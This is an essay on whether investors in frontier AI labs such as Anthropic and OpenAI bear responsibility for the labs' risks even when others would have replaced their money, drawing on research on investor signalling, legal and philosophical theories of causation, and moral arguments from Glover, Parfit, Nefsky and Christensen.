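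The investor's name mattered more for early-stage companies. It attracted strong and weak candidates about equally, so the extra applicants were not just people who chase famous brands. However, the site had no data on who was eventually hired, and the investors named were firms like Kleiner Perkins, whose backing suggests that a company will succeed. Backing from Tallinn or Dai suggests instead that a company is trying to be safe. That would appeal to fewer people, but they are the people a lab needs if it wants staff who take the risks seriously.

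### Do names attract money?

Prominent partners seem to help young companies raise money, though it is hard to separate the partners' influence from their skill at picking winners. In *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999) followed about 300 venture-backed biotechnology companies. Those with prominent corporate partners or shareholders went public sooner and at higher valuations. They attributed much of the benefit to the status a company gains from its partner, because outsiders struggle to judge an unproven drug developer for themselves.

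Founders seem willing to accept a lower price for their shares from a reputable investor. *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) studied start-ups with several competing offers, comparing the prices different investors would pay for the same company. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputable firm, and these firms bought shares at a discount of 10% to 14%. If an ordinary firm would have valued a start-up at $10 million, a highly reputable one could invest at a valuation of roughly $8.6 million to $9 million. The founders may have been paying partly for advice and contacts as well as for the firm's reputation.

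Tallinn believes that Anthropic could have got a better price from venture funds. That fits this pattern, but a wish to avoid the funds' profit motive would explain it equally well.

An early buyer can also influence others through a cascade, in which people copy earlier decisions instead of relying on their own information. Welch (1992) modelled this in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*. Suppose each investor's research is right two times in three, and each can see whether earlier investors bought but not what their research found. The first two investors follow their own research, and both buy. The third should buy even if their own research is discouraging, because two favourable findings outweigh one unfavourable one. So should every later investor, for the same reason. If the company is a bad investment, the first two will both be mistaken one time in nine, and then everyone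 after them will buy too.

In such a queue, buyers' influence falls from a great deal for the first to none for the hundredth. Someone whose judgement others trust more than their own can start a cascade alone, or stop one by publicly declining to buy.

Real investors don't always follow a lead investor. *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, by Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, reports an experiment in which AngelList sent nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 active investors and randomly varied which facts about each start-up they saw. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founders but not to the identity of the existing lead investors; only the least experienced investors responded to that. An experienced venture fund would probably have taken even less notice of Dai, since it could have learned nothing from his participation about Anthropic's chances of making a profit.

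Research on public money gives mixed results. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that companies with both government and private backers raised more in total than companies with private backers alone. *Crowding Out Private Equity* (Cumming and MacIntosh, 2006) concluded that tax-subsidised funds in Canada had driven away so much private money that the total supply of venture capital may have fallen.

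*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) examines why private money follows public money. It compares small energy companies that narrowly won a US government research grant with others that narrowly missed one. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. The companies had used the cash to build prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. Howell found it unlikely that the grant worked by certifying the company's quality.

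The replaceability defence can cover some of the later funding that an investment attracts. If a lab uses $100 million to train a better model, and the model attracts more funding, a replacement investor's $100 million would have had the same result. Only the further funding that comes because of who invested counts as a separate effect.

### Adding the signal to the sum

If I is the sum invested and r is the replacement rate, the lab gains (1 − r) × I in cash that nobody else would have supplied. The investor's name may bring in more. Let m be the money crowded in for each dollar invested, after subtracting whatever the lab would have raised anyway, including any money that a replacement investor's name would have attracted. Then

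additional money = (1 − r + m) × I

Suppose r is 0.99 and m is 0.05. A $100 million investment then gives the lab an extra $6 million, of which $1 million is the investor's own unreplaced cash and $5 million comes from the signal. An investor who considered only replacement would underestimate the effect by a factor of six.

In the invented round, m is zero unless the lab enlarges the round or raises the price. If the investor's presence persuades five more funds to apply, the lab turns away 505 orders instead of 500. The investor's reputation could still attract the $5 million outside this round, from a lender or from a backer in a later round, when money is tighter.

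A small investment can have a large m. If a respected researcher invests $100,000 and this persuades others to put in $1 million that the lab could not have raised elsewhere, m is 10. The lab ends up $1 million better off even if someone else would have replaced the researcher's $100,000. So Dai could reasonably worry about a sum that his critic called trivial.

The value of m could also be negative. Some venture funds might avoid a lab whose backers seem likely to delay its products, and a replacement investor might have been more prestigious.

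The formula leaves out staff. If an engineer joins because of an investor's name, how much that adds depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. A famous lab with thousands of applicants can fill most posts with someone almost as good. But in 2021 Anthropic needed people who could train very large language models, and few people in the world could. Persuading even two or three of them to join could have been worth more to the company than a small investor's cash.

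### Whose name matters?

Investors have the largest m when they invest early, understand the technology and have a reputation for caution. Early on, outsiders have little other evidence about the company. Expertise gives them a reason to defer to the investor, and caution makes the investor's approval informative, since outsiders learn nothing about a company when its backer invests in every AI company. Tallinn had all three qualities in 2021. Dai had most of them within a much smaller circle, although as a member of a pooled vehicle he would have been almost invisible unless Anthropic or its recruiters had mentioned him.

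A hedge fund that bought Anthropic's shares at $83 in November 2026 had an m very close to zero. By then the company had published accounts, a huge order book and millions of users, so nobody needed the fund's opinion. An index fund's purchase reveals even less, because everyone knows it buys whatever is in its index. A famous critic of the labs might have been an exception. If Yudkowsky had announced that he was buying Anthropic's shares, it would have made the news and probably reassured some people who were wondering whether to work there.

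Investors who use the replaceability defence because they take the dangers seriously are therefore more likely than most to attract other money and staff, if others know of their concern. A pension fund with no view on AI risk has a small m, but it rarely needs the defence.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was already among the largest funders of work on AI risk.

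Open Philanthropy's grant made up roughly a fifth of all donations to OpenAI's non-profit, so it may have been harder to replace than the $1 billion in pledges announced at OpenAI's launch in 2015 suggested. Donors gave far less than that. OpenAI later disclosed that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come not from the money but from a partnership in which its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee safety. Whatever the partnership achieved, it made Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI unusually public. Another donor could have given $30 million, but hardly any could have shown people worried about AI that a leading funder in their own field considered OpenAI worth supporting.

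Nobody has measured how many people Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant persuaded to fund or join OpenAI. Some of Open Philanthropy's critics regard the grant as a disaster, while Samin credits OpenAI's non-profit structure with attracting much of its early talent, and that structure would have attracted them without the grant. If other donors would have replaced half of the money, the grant's direct effect was $15 million, and Open Philanthropy's name would have had to bring in another $15 million to match it. That is small beside the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019, but Microsoft probably took little notice of a charity's opinion. Researchers deciding whether they could work at OpenAI with a clear conscience had more reason to consider it.

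## Is a replaceable investor still a cause?

Many investors have no special reputation and bring a lab nothing but cash. Suppose the investor in the running case is one of them and r is exactly 1, so somebody else would have supplied the same money on the same terms. The purchase then made no difference to what the lab did. The investor may still have been a cause of it, because lawyers and philosophers know many cases in which someone plainly caused an outcome that would have happened anyway.

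No AI catastrophe has happened, so no investor has caused one. But if the hypothetical lab uses its $10 billion to train a dangerous new model, the investor may be among the causes of the training run and of any disaster it leads to.

### Where the simple test goes wrong

On the simplest view, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and the UK Supreme Court accepted in 2021 that it works in the vast majority of cases. A fully replaceable investor fails the test because the lab would have received the same funding anyway.

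The but-for test fails, however, in cases of overdetermination, where more causes are present than the outcome needed. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) discusses American lawsuits in which two fires merged and destroyed somebody's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, removing just one would not have saved it. The test therefore implies that neither fire contributed, which is absurd.

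The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him. The second sees the shot and holds fire, but would have fired if the first had not. The dictator would have died anyway, but the first assassin obviously caused his death.

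The running case can involve both problems. The 500 investors whom the lab turned away are like the second assassin, because they were ready to pay but the lab already had enough money. The 100 who paid may also have overdetermined the outcome, depending on how much the lab needed. If the training run required the whole $10 billion, all 100 payments were needed and the backups are the only complication. If $8 billion would have been enough, 80 investors could have paid for it and 20 of the 100 were unnecessary, although nobody can identify which 20.

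### Lewis's chains

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis tried to rescue the simple test by applying it one step at a time. On his theory, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin taking aim. The dictator's death depends on the bullet because the second assassin has already decided not to fire by the time it is in the air. No such chain connects the second assassin to the death.

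A similar chain leads from the investor to the lab's bank account. The $100 million would not have arrived without the investor's order. If the payment had gone astray after the round closed, the lab would have been $100 million short the next morning, because it had already turned the other buyers away.

The later steps in the chain are less secure. Even after the round had closed, the lab could have called one of the rejected investors and had the money within a week, long before it paid for the last chips, so the training run doesn't depend on the original investor's payment. The chain also fails if the lab needed only 80 of its investors, since it could have trained the model without any particular one of them. Lewis thought people have no clear judgements about this kind of overdetermination, and did not want to test a theory on it.

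Lewis's theory has the same trouble with a much-discussed story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and smashes it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Suzy clearly broke the bottle. But even when her rock is in mid-air, the smashing doesn't depend on it, because Billy's rock would smash the bottle anyway.

Lewis later suggested comparing Suzy's throw with an identical one on a day when Billy is absent. Her rock does exactly the same thing on both days, so if it breaks the bottle on one, it does so on the other. Similarly, if the invented round had had no waiting list, the investor's money would clearly have helped to pay for the model, and it would have gone from the investor to the lab and on to the chip-maker in the same way. It is hard to see why having 500 people on a waiting list, who paid nothing, should change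 what that money did.

In 2000 Lewis proposed testing instead whether small changes to one event would have changed the other. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier, the bottle would have broken earlier, while a small change to Billy's throw would have had no effect. Similarly, if the investor had sent $90 million instead of $100 million, the lab would have had to find the other $10 million, but the same cut to a rejected investor's offer would not have changed the lab's funding.

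This proposal probably counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions rain that delays a forest fire by a month. The rain affects when the fire happens, but few people would say it caused the fire. If an investor's lawyers held up the closing by a week, that might delay the training run, but it would be just as odd to call the legal delay a cause of the model.

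### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Wright defends a test that the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré first proposed in 1959. Under this test, known as NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), a condition contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without it. As *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains, the condition has to be necessary only within that set, even if other sets were also sufficient.

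In the round with 20 surplus investors, any 80 of the 100, together with the lab's engineers, chips and electricity, were enough for the training run. If a group of 80 includes the investor in question, removing that investor leaves 79 and the lab is $100 million short. So the investor was a cause, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other 99.

Courts have reached similar conclusions. Wright describes a 1904 New York case in which 26 mill owners each put a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. No single mill's sewage was enough to cause this harm, and probably none was necessary for it. The court held that all of them had caused the injury.

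The UK Supreme Court considered an argument even closer to the investor's in a test case on insurance during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some businesses had insured themselves against losses following an outbreak of disease within 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed its restrictions anyway because of cases elsewhere. The judges compared this to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. It would be absurd to say that nobody's push caused the bus to fall just because no single push was necessary. They decided that each case of illness was a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions. They were interpreting insurance contracts, so the ruling does not settle what counts as a cause everywhere, but it shows that a court can reject the argument that something would have happened anyway.

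The court disagreed with Wright about very small contributions. Wright thinks that if a million people each add a teaspoon of water to a flood, every teaspoon contributes to the damage, though nobody should be liable for adding one. The court thought that whether such a small contribution counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking. The disagreement matters little for an investor who supplied 1% of a funding round, but more for a saver whose pension fund put $50 of their money into it.

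Wright's test gives the right answer about the 500 rejected investors only if "sufficient" means what Wright says it does, that every step needed to produce the outcome actually happened. A second fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause, because there was no house left for it to burn. Similarly, an order for shares does not fund anything unless the money arrives.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that this requirement is harder to state than it looks. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. The poisoned tea still seems sufficient for her death, because either she lives long enough for the poison to kill her or she is already dead. A rejected investor's order likewise seems sufficient for the lab to get its money, because either the lab needs the order and accepts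 it or it already has the money. But the rejected investor did not fund the lab, just as Claire did not kill Pamela.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives a more precise definition of a cause, inspired by the NESS test. The definition uses equations to describe how events affect one another, and under certain conditions it agrees with one that Halpern had developed with another computer scientist, Judea Pearl.

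### Holding the backup still

The Halpern–Pearl definition starts from a list of variables and a rule for how each depends on the others. One event is a cause of another if the second depends on the first while certain other facts are held fixed. Much of the debate is about which facts may be held fixed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) proposes a version in which those facts must be held at their actual values.

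To see how this works, suppose that the invented lab needs all $10 billion and that only one other investor is waiting.

- I is 1 if the investor pays and 0 if not.
- W is 1 if the other investor is waiting and 0 if not.
- P is 1 if the waiting investor's money reaches the lab, which happens only if W = 1 and I = 0.
- T is 1 if the lab trains the model, which happens if I = 1 or P = 1.

In fact the investor pays, so I = 1, W = 1, P = 0 and T = 1. If we change I to 0 and let the other variables change in response, P becomes 1 and T stays at 1, which is the investor's defence. But if we change I to 0 and hold P at its actual value of 0, T becomes 0. The investor's payment was therefore a cause of the training run.

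The waiting investor was not a cause. If we change W to 0, T remains 1 because the first investor has paid, and this is still true when we hold other facts at their real values.

We hold P at 0, even though the waiting investor would have paid if asked, because we want to find out what produced the actual training run, and that investor's money had no part in it. Halpern blames Suzy for the same reason, because her rock, not Billy's, hit the bottle.

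The answer is slightly different when the round has more investors than the lab needed. If 100 invested and the lab needed only 80, removing one leaves 99, so on the 2015 definition no single investor is a cause. Removing 21 leaves 79, and the lab can't train the model. Any group of 21 is therefore a cause, and each member is "part of a cause", which Halpern thinks is often what people mean by a cause in ordinary speech. Under earlier versions of the definition, we can imagine that 20 other investors had not paid, so each investor counts as a cause in their own right.

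An investor might try to exploit a refinement described by Halpern, in which we may consider an alternative to what happened only if it is at least as normal. This helps to explain why we blame a patient's own doctor, and not the other 99 doctors in the hospital, for failing to treat them. Investors usually buy shares in a promising company when they can, so one might argue that refusing would have been less normal than buying, and that the purchase was therefore not a cause.

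But what is normal depends on moral standards as well as on what people usually do. Someone who thinks it is wrong to fund a catastrophic risk can say that refusing was the normal course. We would have to decide whether investors ought to fund the lab before we could decide whether they caused anything, so this version can't settle the argument. Halpern concedes that a modeller can make almost any causal claim come out false by choosing what counts as normal.

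### How much of a cause?

An investor might admit to being a cause but claim to be a very minor one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure this. They count the smallest number of other facts, k, that we would have to change before the outcome depended on the person in question. That person's "degree of responsibility" is then

1/(k + 1)

If a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

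If the invented lab needed 80 of its 100 investors, 20 others would have to drop out before the investor became pivotal, meaning the lab could not have trained the model without that investor. The investor's degree is therefore 1/21, or just under 5%. The table shows how the degree changes with the number of investors the lab needed. It ignores the 500 waiting investors for now.

| Investors the lab needed | Others who must drop out (k) | Each investor's degree | Total for all 100 |
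|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 1/21 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 1/51 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 99 | 1/100 | 1 |

The degrees are not shares of a whole, as the last column shows. They also change abruptly, since one unneeded investor is enough to halve everyone's degree.

The investor will rarely know which row applies. Chockler and Halpern suggest averaging the rows' values, weighted by how probable each row is. If the investor thinks it equally likely that the lab needed 80 investors or all 100, the average is (1/21 + 1)/2, or about 0.52. They call this average the "degree of blame". Neither measure is a moral verdict, because both leave out people's intentions and what else they could have done.

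The waiting investors paid nothing, so their degree of responsibility is 0. If we keep their actions fixed, they add nothing to k, and the investor's degree remains 1/21. But we then have to imagine a lab that runs short of money while 500 people are trying to give it some. Chockler and Halpern accept that one might reject such a scenario as unreasonable. In the bottle story, Suzy's degree is 1 if we allow a scenario in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if we don't.

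In the running case, ruling out the strange scenario means that the 500 must disappear as well as the 20 surplus investors, so k is 520 and the degree falls to 1/521. If half of the waiting orders turned out to be padding, the degree would rise to 1/271, even though the investor had done nothing different. Replaceability therefore never brings the degree to zero, but it can make an investor a much smaller cause on this measure, depending on a choice about which Chockler and Halpern are undecided.

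Halpern admits the formula is "naive" and suggests alternatives. One, 1/2ᵏ, would reduce the investor's degree of responsibility from 1/21 to about one in a million. The original formula also counts people instead of dollars, which is a poor fit for rounds like OpenAI's, where a few companies supplied most of the money.

Suppose a lab needs $8 billion and receives $9 billion from a chip company and $1 billion from a fund. If the chip company could only have paid everything or nothing, the fund is not a cause on the Halpern–Pearl definition. If the chip company could have paid $7.5 billion instead, the fund is a cause, because its money would then have been needed. Halpern makes the same point about two polluters and thinks the answer should depend on the choices that were really open to the larger one. On Wright's version of the NESS test, the fund is a cause either way, because its money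 was enough together with at least $7 billion from somebody else.

Philosophers also disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees defend a measure based on the NESS test. Alex Kaiserman distinguishes measures of how far an outcome depended on someone from measures of how much they contributed to it. The two kinds of measure can give very different results for a replaceable investor, who supplied 1% of the lab's new money but made no difference to the outcome.

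The UK Supreme Court refused to weigh causes in this way. The insurers had argued that the local cases of disease were too few to matter compared with all the others. The court answered that each business's loss was indivisible, so the question of whether the local cases caused it had to be answered yes or no. A training run that either happens or doesn't is indivisible in much the same sense.

### Is the investor only a switch?

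An investor could accept all this about fires and assassins and still deny that buying shares is like throwing a rock. Suppose a railway switch sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right, but both tracks lead to the same station. Moving the switch affects the train's route, but most people would deny that it causes the train to arrive. Similarly, perhaps the investor only affected where the lab's money came from.

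Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual theories give the wrong answer about switches because of how they handle overdetermination and preemption. If we hold fixed the fact that no train used the right-hand track, the train's arrival at the station depends on the switch, so the switch counts as a cause. The same method made the investor a cause, so the investor can fairly ask why anyone should trust it.

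Another example supports the investor. Someone throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. The salts did not cause the second fire, even though they changed the flame that did. One explanation, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the two steps concern different contrasts. The salts explain why the flame was purple rather than yellow, but the second fire started because there was a flame at all. Similarly, the investor could say that the purchase explains why the lab had their money rather than someone else's, but the training run happened because the lab had money at all.

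However, the first assassin could likewise say that her shot determined only whose bullet would kill the dictator, and that he died because somebody's bullet hit him. Nobody would conclude that she did not cause his death, so this redescription can't be enough to clear the investor either.

The switch is a better comparison for a banker choosing between two equal orders. The banker decides whose money will reach the lab but supplies none of it. The investor's $100 million went to the lab and paid for chips, just as the assassin's bullet hit the dictator. This is a reason to count the investor, but not the banker, as a cause, although philosophers have struggled to turn the distinction into a definition that works in every case.

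Even if the investor won this argument, it might not help much. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has argued that people can be responsible for outcomes they didn't cause. In one of her examples, two workers can prevent an explosion only if both press a button at the same moment, and each independently fails to do so. Because the other button stayed unpressed, pressing one would have changed nothing, and Sartorio denies that either failure caused the explosion. But both workers seem responsible for it. (On the NESS test, each failure was a cause, since one unpressed button was enough.)

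### The lab's own choices

The investor might also blame the lab. Buying shares doesn't train a model. The lab's engineers and executives decide to train it, and they could have spent the money more cautiously.

The law sometimes lets a later person's choice relieve an earlier person of responsibility. Halpern gives an example in which Anne carelessly spills petrol. If Bob then carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is still a cause of the fire. If Bob throws the cigarette in to start a fire, Hart and Honoré say she is not a cause. They also declined to apply the NESS test to people who merely give others an opportunity to act, which is one way to describe an investor.

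Wright rejects these exceptions, arguing that Anne contributed to the fire in both cases and that whether the law should hold her responsible for what Bob did is a separate question. The UK Supreme Court also said that human actions generally do not break the connection between a cause and its effect, provided they are not "wholly unreasonable or erratic".

A lab that spends its investors' money on training a more capable model is doing what it told them it would do, and most of them bought the shares because they expected it. If the lab's staff take a risk they should not have taken, they resemble Bob when he was careless, and the investors remain causes even on Hart and Honoré's view. If a criminal steals the model and deliberately uses it to kill people, Hart and Honoré would have a much better case for not counting the investors as causes.

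The argument that the staff's choices stop an investor from being a cause doesn't depend on whether the investor is replaceable. If those choices stop the hundredth investor from being a cause of a disaster, they do the same for a sole backer without whom the lab would have closed. If they don't, the replaceable investor helped to cause the disaster, even though it would have happened anyway. Whether someone can be to blame for such a contribution is a moral question, which we can't answer by defining "cause".

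## Does making no difference remove responsibility?

The moral premise of the investor's defence is that people are not responsible for outcomes their acts did not change. A hired killer could appeal to it too. Suppose two killers want the same job. One takes it and shoots the victim. If he had refused, the other would have shot the victim at the same time and in the same way. The victim is no worse off because the first killer took the job, but hardly anyone would say that the killer did nothing wrong.

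In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) pointed out that someone is always willing to work as a hired killer, or as chief torturer for a brutal police force. Most people refuse to take "someone else would have done it" seriously as an excuse for such work. Glover still thought the excuse was very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, and he eventually accepted it in some cases.

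### Beans and chemical weapons

Glover first considered the claim that an act makes too small a difference to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's plateful. A week later they want to do it again but have qualms. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice losing one. So this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and the villagers go just as hungry as before.

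Glover answered with the principle of divisibility, under which, if harm comes in degrees and a hundred similar acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm, not as zero. Each bandit took 100 beans in total, so each is responsible for one lunch, as in the first raid. Glover contrasted this with voting, where a candidate either wins or loses and a surplus vote does not change the result.

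The principle is a good reply to an investor who says that $100 million is too little to matter, provided the danger grows gradually with the lab's budget. It doesn't answer the replaceability defence, because if another hungry bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out, the villagers lose just as many beans when one bandit stays at home.

Glover treated "someone else will do it" as a separate argument. His main example was a scientist considering a job in chemical-weapons research, much like Bernard Williams's George. Glover thought the best way to challenge the scientist was to look for side effects. For example, the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness, so if one of them takes the weapons job, the scientist can look for more valuable work than that applicant would otherwise have done.

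The same applies to money. If the investor refuses and a hedge fund buys the shares instead, the lab raises just as much, but the investor still has $100 million and could spend it on vaccines, which the hedge fund would not have done. So even someone who cares only about outcomes can't infer from r = 1 that buying the shares was the right choice. This objection is very weak, though, if the investor would otherwise have bought government bonds.

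Glover also thought that a scientist who refused on principle might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, while one who took the job would look like a hypocrite when campaigning against such research. Doing work one despises can also destroy the self-respect that people need to behave well elsewhere. But for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects could favour taking the job, and Glover concluded that we should then accept the excuse.

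Jonathan Glover rejected the view, which he took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel Prize speech, that people should refuse to do harm themselves even if someone else will do it anyway. He argued that refusing often leaves other people worse off. In a story by Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself.

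This objection is much weaker against an investor who refuses to fund a lab. Nobody dies because a fund passes up a profit, and the investor bears most of the loss. Glover may be right about Jim, but that doesn't show that an investor should put a good return ahead of avoiding complicity.

### Who belongs to the group?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) held that an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it. But he argued that an act that harms no one by this test can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly.

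Parfit gave the example of the harmless torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim, and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any one turn, but ends up in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit believed that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so that each torturer does add to it. But he preferred an explanation that doesn't depend on this belief, that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together.

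The hundred investors in the running case look rather like the torturers, but less so once we ask who belongs to the group. Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without that limit, Fred Astaire would count as a murderer alongside two killers, because the victim would have lived if all three had acted differently.

This rule leaves out Fred Astaire, but it also leaves out the hired killer. The victim would have lived if the client had never offered the money, so the client alone is the smallest group. Parfit accepted a similar result in a case where X gives a man a fatal poison and Y, to save another person's life, does something that kills the man at once. He thought that Y acts rightly and that X is the real murderer. This view is plausible when Y is saving a life, but much less plausible when Y is acting for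 $50,000.

The rule works no better for the invented round. Suppose the lab needed the full $10 billion. With 600 investors willing to pay, 501 would have to refuse before the lab ran short. At least 401 of those paid nothing, so the group that "together" funded the model would consist mostly of people who did not fund it. If five directors could have cancelled the training run, they are a much smaller group, and it includes no investors.

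Parfit knew that there is sometimes no single smallest group, and in those cases he relied on what people know. In his version of the story about thirsty men in the desert, the water cart is already full when someone arrives with another pint. Parfit held that people have no moral reason to join a group doing good if they believe that it is larger than it needs to be, or would be if they joined. He didn't extend this rule to groups that do harm. If it does apply to them, an investor who knows that a funding round will fill has no moral reason to stay out of it.

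We could instead count only the people who contributed. That includes the hired killer and the 100 investors, and excludes everyone who was waiting to replace them. This fits most people's judgement of the killer, but the group it picks out made no difference, because if all 100 investors had refused, 100 of the 500 behind them would have taken their places. Anyone who condemns the 100 for what they did together must therefore object to their taking part, whatever would have happened otherwise.

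### Helping while the outcome is open

Nefsky has tried to explain how taking part can matter even when it makes no difference. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) described a voter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards electing Hillary Clinton. If someone points out that one vote almost certainly won't change the result, the voter will probably turn to other justifications, such as her duty as a citizen. Nefsky thinks the voter's original idea was right in an important way.

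Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) turns this into a test. An act helps to bring about an outcome if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in that way. A pint of water helps as long as the men might still go thirsty because there is too little water, but it is superfluous once enough is certain to reach them.

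If we extend this test to harms, it condemns some investors and not others. OpenAI's round still had $9 billion unfilled in late 2026, so anyone who invested then was helping to fund the company, even if no single $100 million decided what it could build. In the last days of Anthropic's share sale, orders were close to seven times the original supply. There was no longer a realistic danger of too few investors, so late orders weren't needed and the test doesn't condemn the people who placed them.

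Taken literally, the test makes the timing of an order matter far too much. By that standard, a fund that ordered Anthropic's shares in the first hour, before anyone knew how the sale would go, helped the company, but one that ordered five days later did not. Yet both paid $83 a share, and the company received money from both. It is hard to believe that only the early fund bears any responsibility.

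The result also depends heavily on how unlikely a failure can be and still count. The orders weren't binding, so a market crash could have led investors to withdraw them all at any time before the sale closed. If that possibility is enough to keep the outcome open, nearly every investor helps. If failure has to be reasonably likely, the test starts to resemble a calculation of the expected difference each investor makes.

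Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if people have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies. The hired killer is a problem for anyone who uses Nefsky's test to clear the investor. The client had a second killer ready, so the murder was never going to fail for lack of a killer. By Nefsky's test the first killer's help was superfluous, but he still committed murder. Similarly, an investor in a round that is certain to fill can say that they did not "help" in Nefsky's sense, but that doesn't show the purchase was innocent.

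### "If we don't sell, others will"

Politicians have long used the replaceability defence for arms sales. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair arguing in 2002 that if Britain closed down its defence industry, someone else would supply the same arms. In 2014, Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. The foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called this "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

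The political theorist James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument. Some of his objections are factual. In The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified?*, he points out that competition between sellers lowers prices, which lets a regime buy more weapons. He also criticises governments for treating other suppliers' intentions as fixed, even though governments spend much of their time trying to change each other's minds. Britain, for example, could have asked the Americans not to sell tear gas either. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) adds that buyers who lose access to American weapons don't switch suppliers as easily as the slogan implies.

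Christensen (2020), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, also asks what a seller has to know before using the argument. An official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence seems to act wrongly, even if another supplier turns out to have been ready. Christensen thinks sellers should start by presuming that a sale will make a difference, because buyers usually choose a supplier for some advantage, such as price or quality. A lab that picks 100 investors out of 600 may likewise have chosen a particular investor for their patience or contacts, in which case the replacement would have been its second choice.

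Christensen then separates conditional sellers, who sell only when they expect to make no difference, from unconditional sellers, who would sell regardless. The same distinction applies to investors. An investor might defend buying Anthropic's shares on the grounds that others were queuing for them, but also have put money into OpenAI's unfilled round. That investor would evidently have bought Anthropic's shares without a queue, so the queue wasn't their reason for buying, even if there was one.

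Christensen thinks even a conditional seller may do some harm by insulting the regime's victims, who can reasonably conclude that the seller cares little about them. Offers, unlike sales, don't replace each other, so five countries offering tear gas deliver five insults. By this reasoning, all 600 investors who placed orders insulted the public, including the 500 who got nothing. That is a real harm if people hear about it, but it seems a minor part of what is wrong with arming a dictator or risking a catastrophe. A secret sale would insult nobody, yet most people would not think it any better. Christensen replies that there are strong independent reasons to want arms sales in the open.

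Christensen mentions a more promising objection but doesn't pursue it. In a variation on Jim's story by the philosopher Victor Tadros, the soldier intends to kill just one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to kill the villager instead. The villager will die either way, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to accept. Christensen suggests that arms sellers similarly exploit their victims, since they profit from these people being at the mercy of a regime that others are willing to arm. Funeral directors also profit from misfortune, but they do so by making it easier to bear.

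### Who has a complaint?

Defenders can reply that critics have not identified anyone the investor harmed. Suppose the lab's new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a nurse in Lagos who has never heard of the lab, and the chance is the same whether or not this investor buys the shares. She has a serious complaint against the lab, and perhaps against a government that failed to stop it. But the investor can answer that refusing to buy would have meant giving up a large profit without making her any safer.

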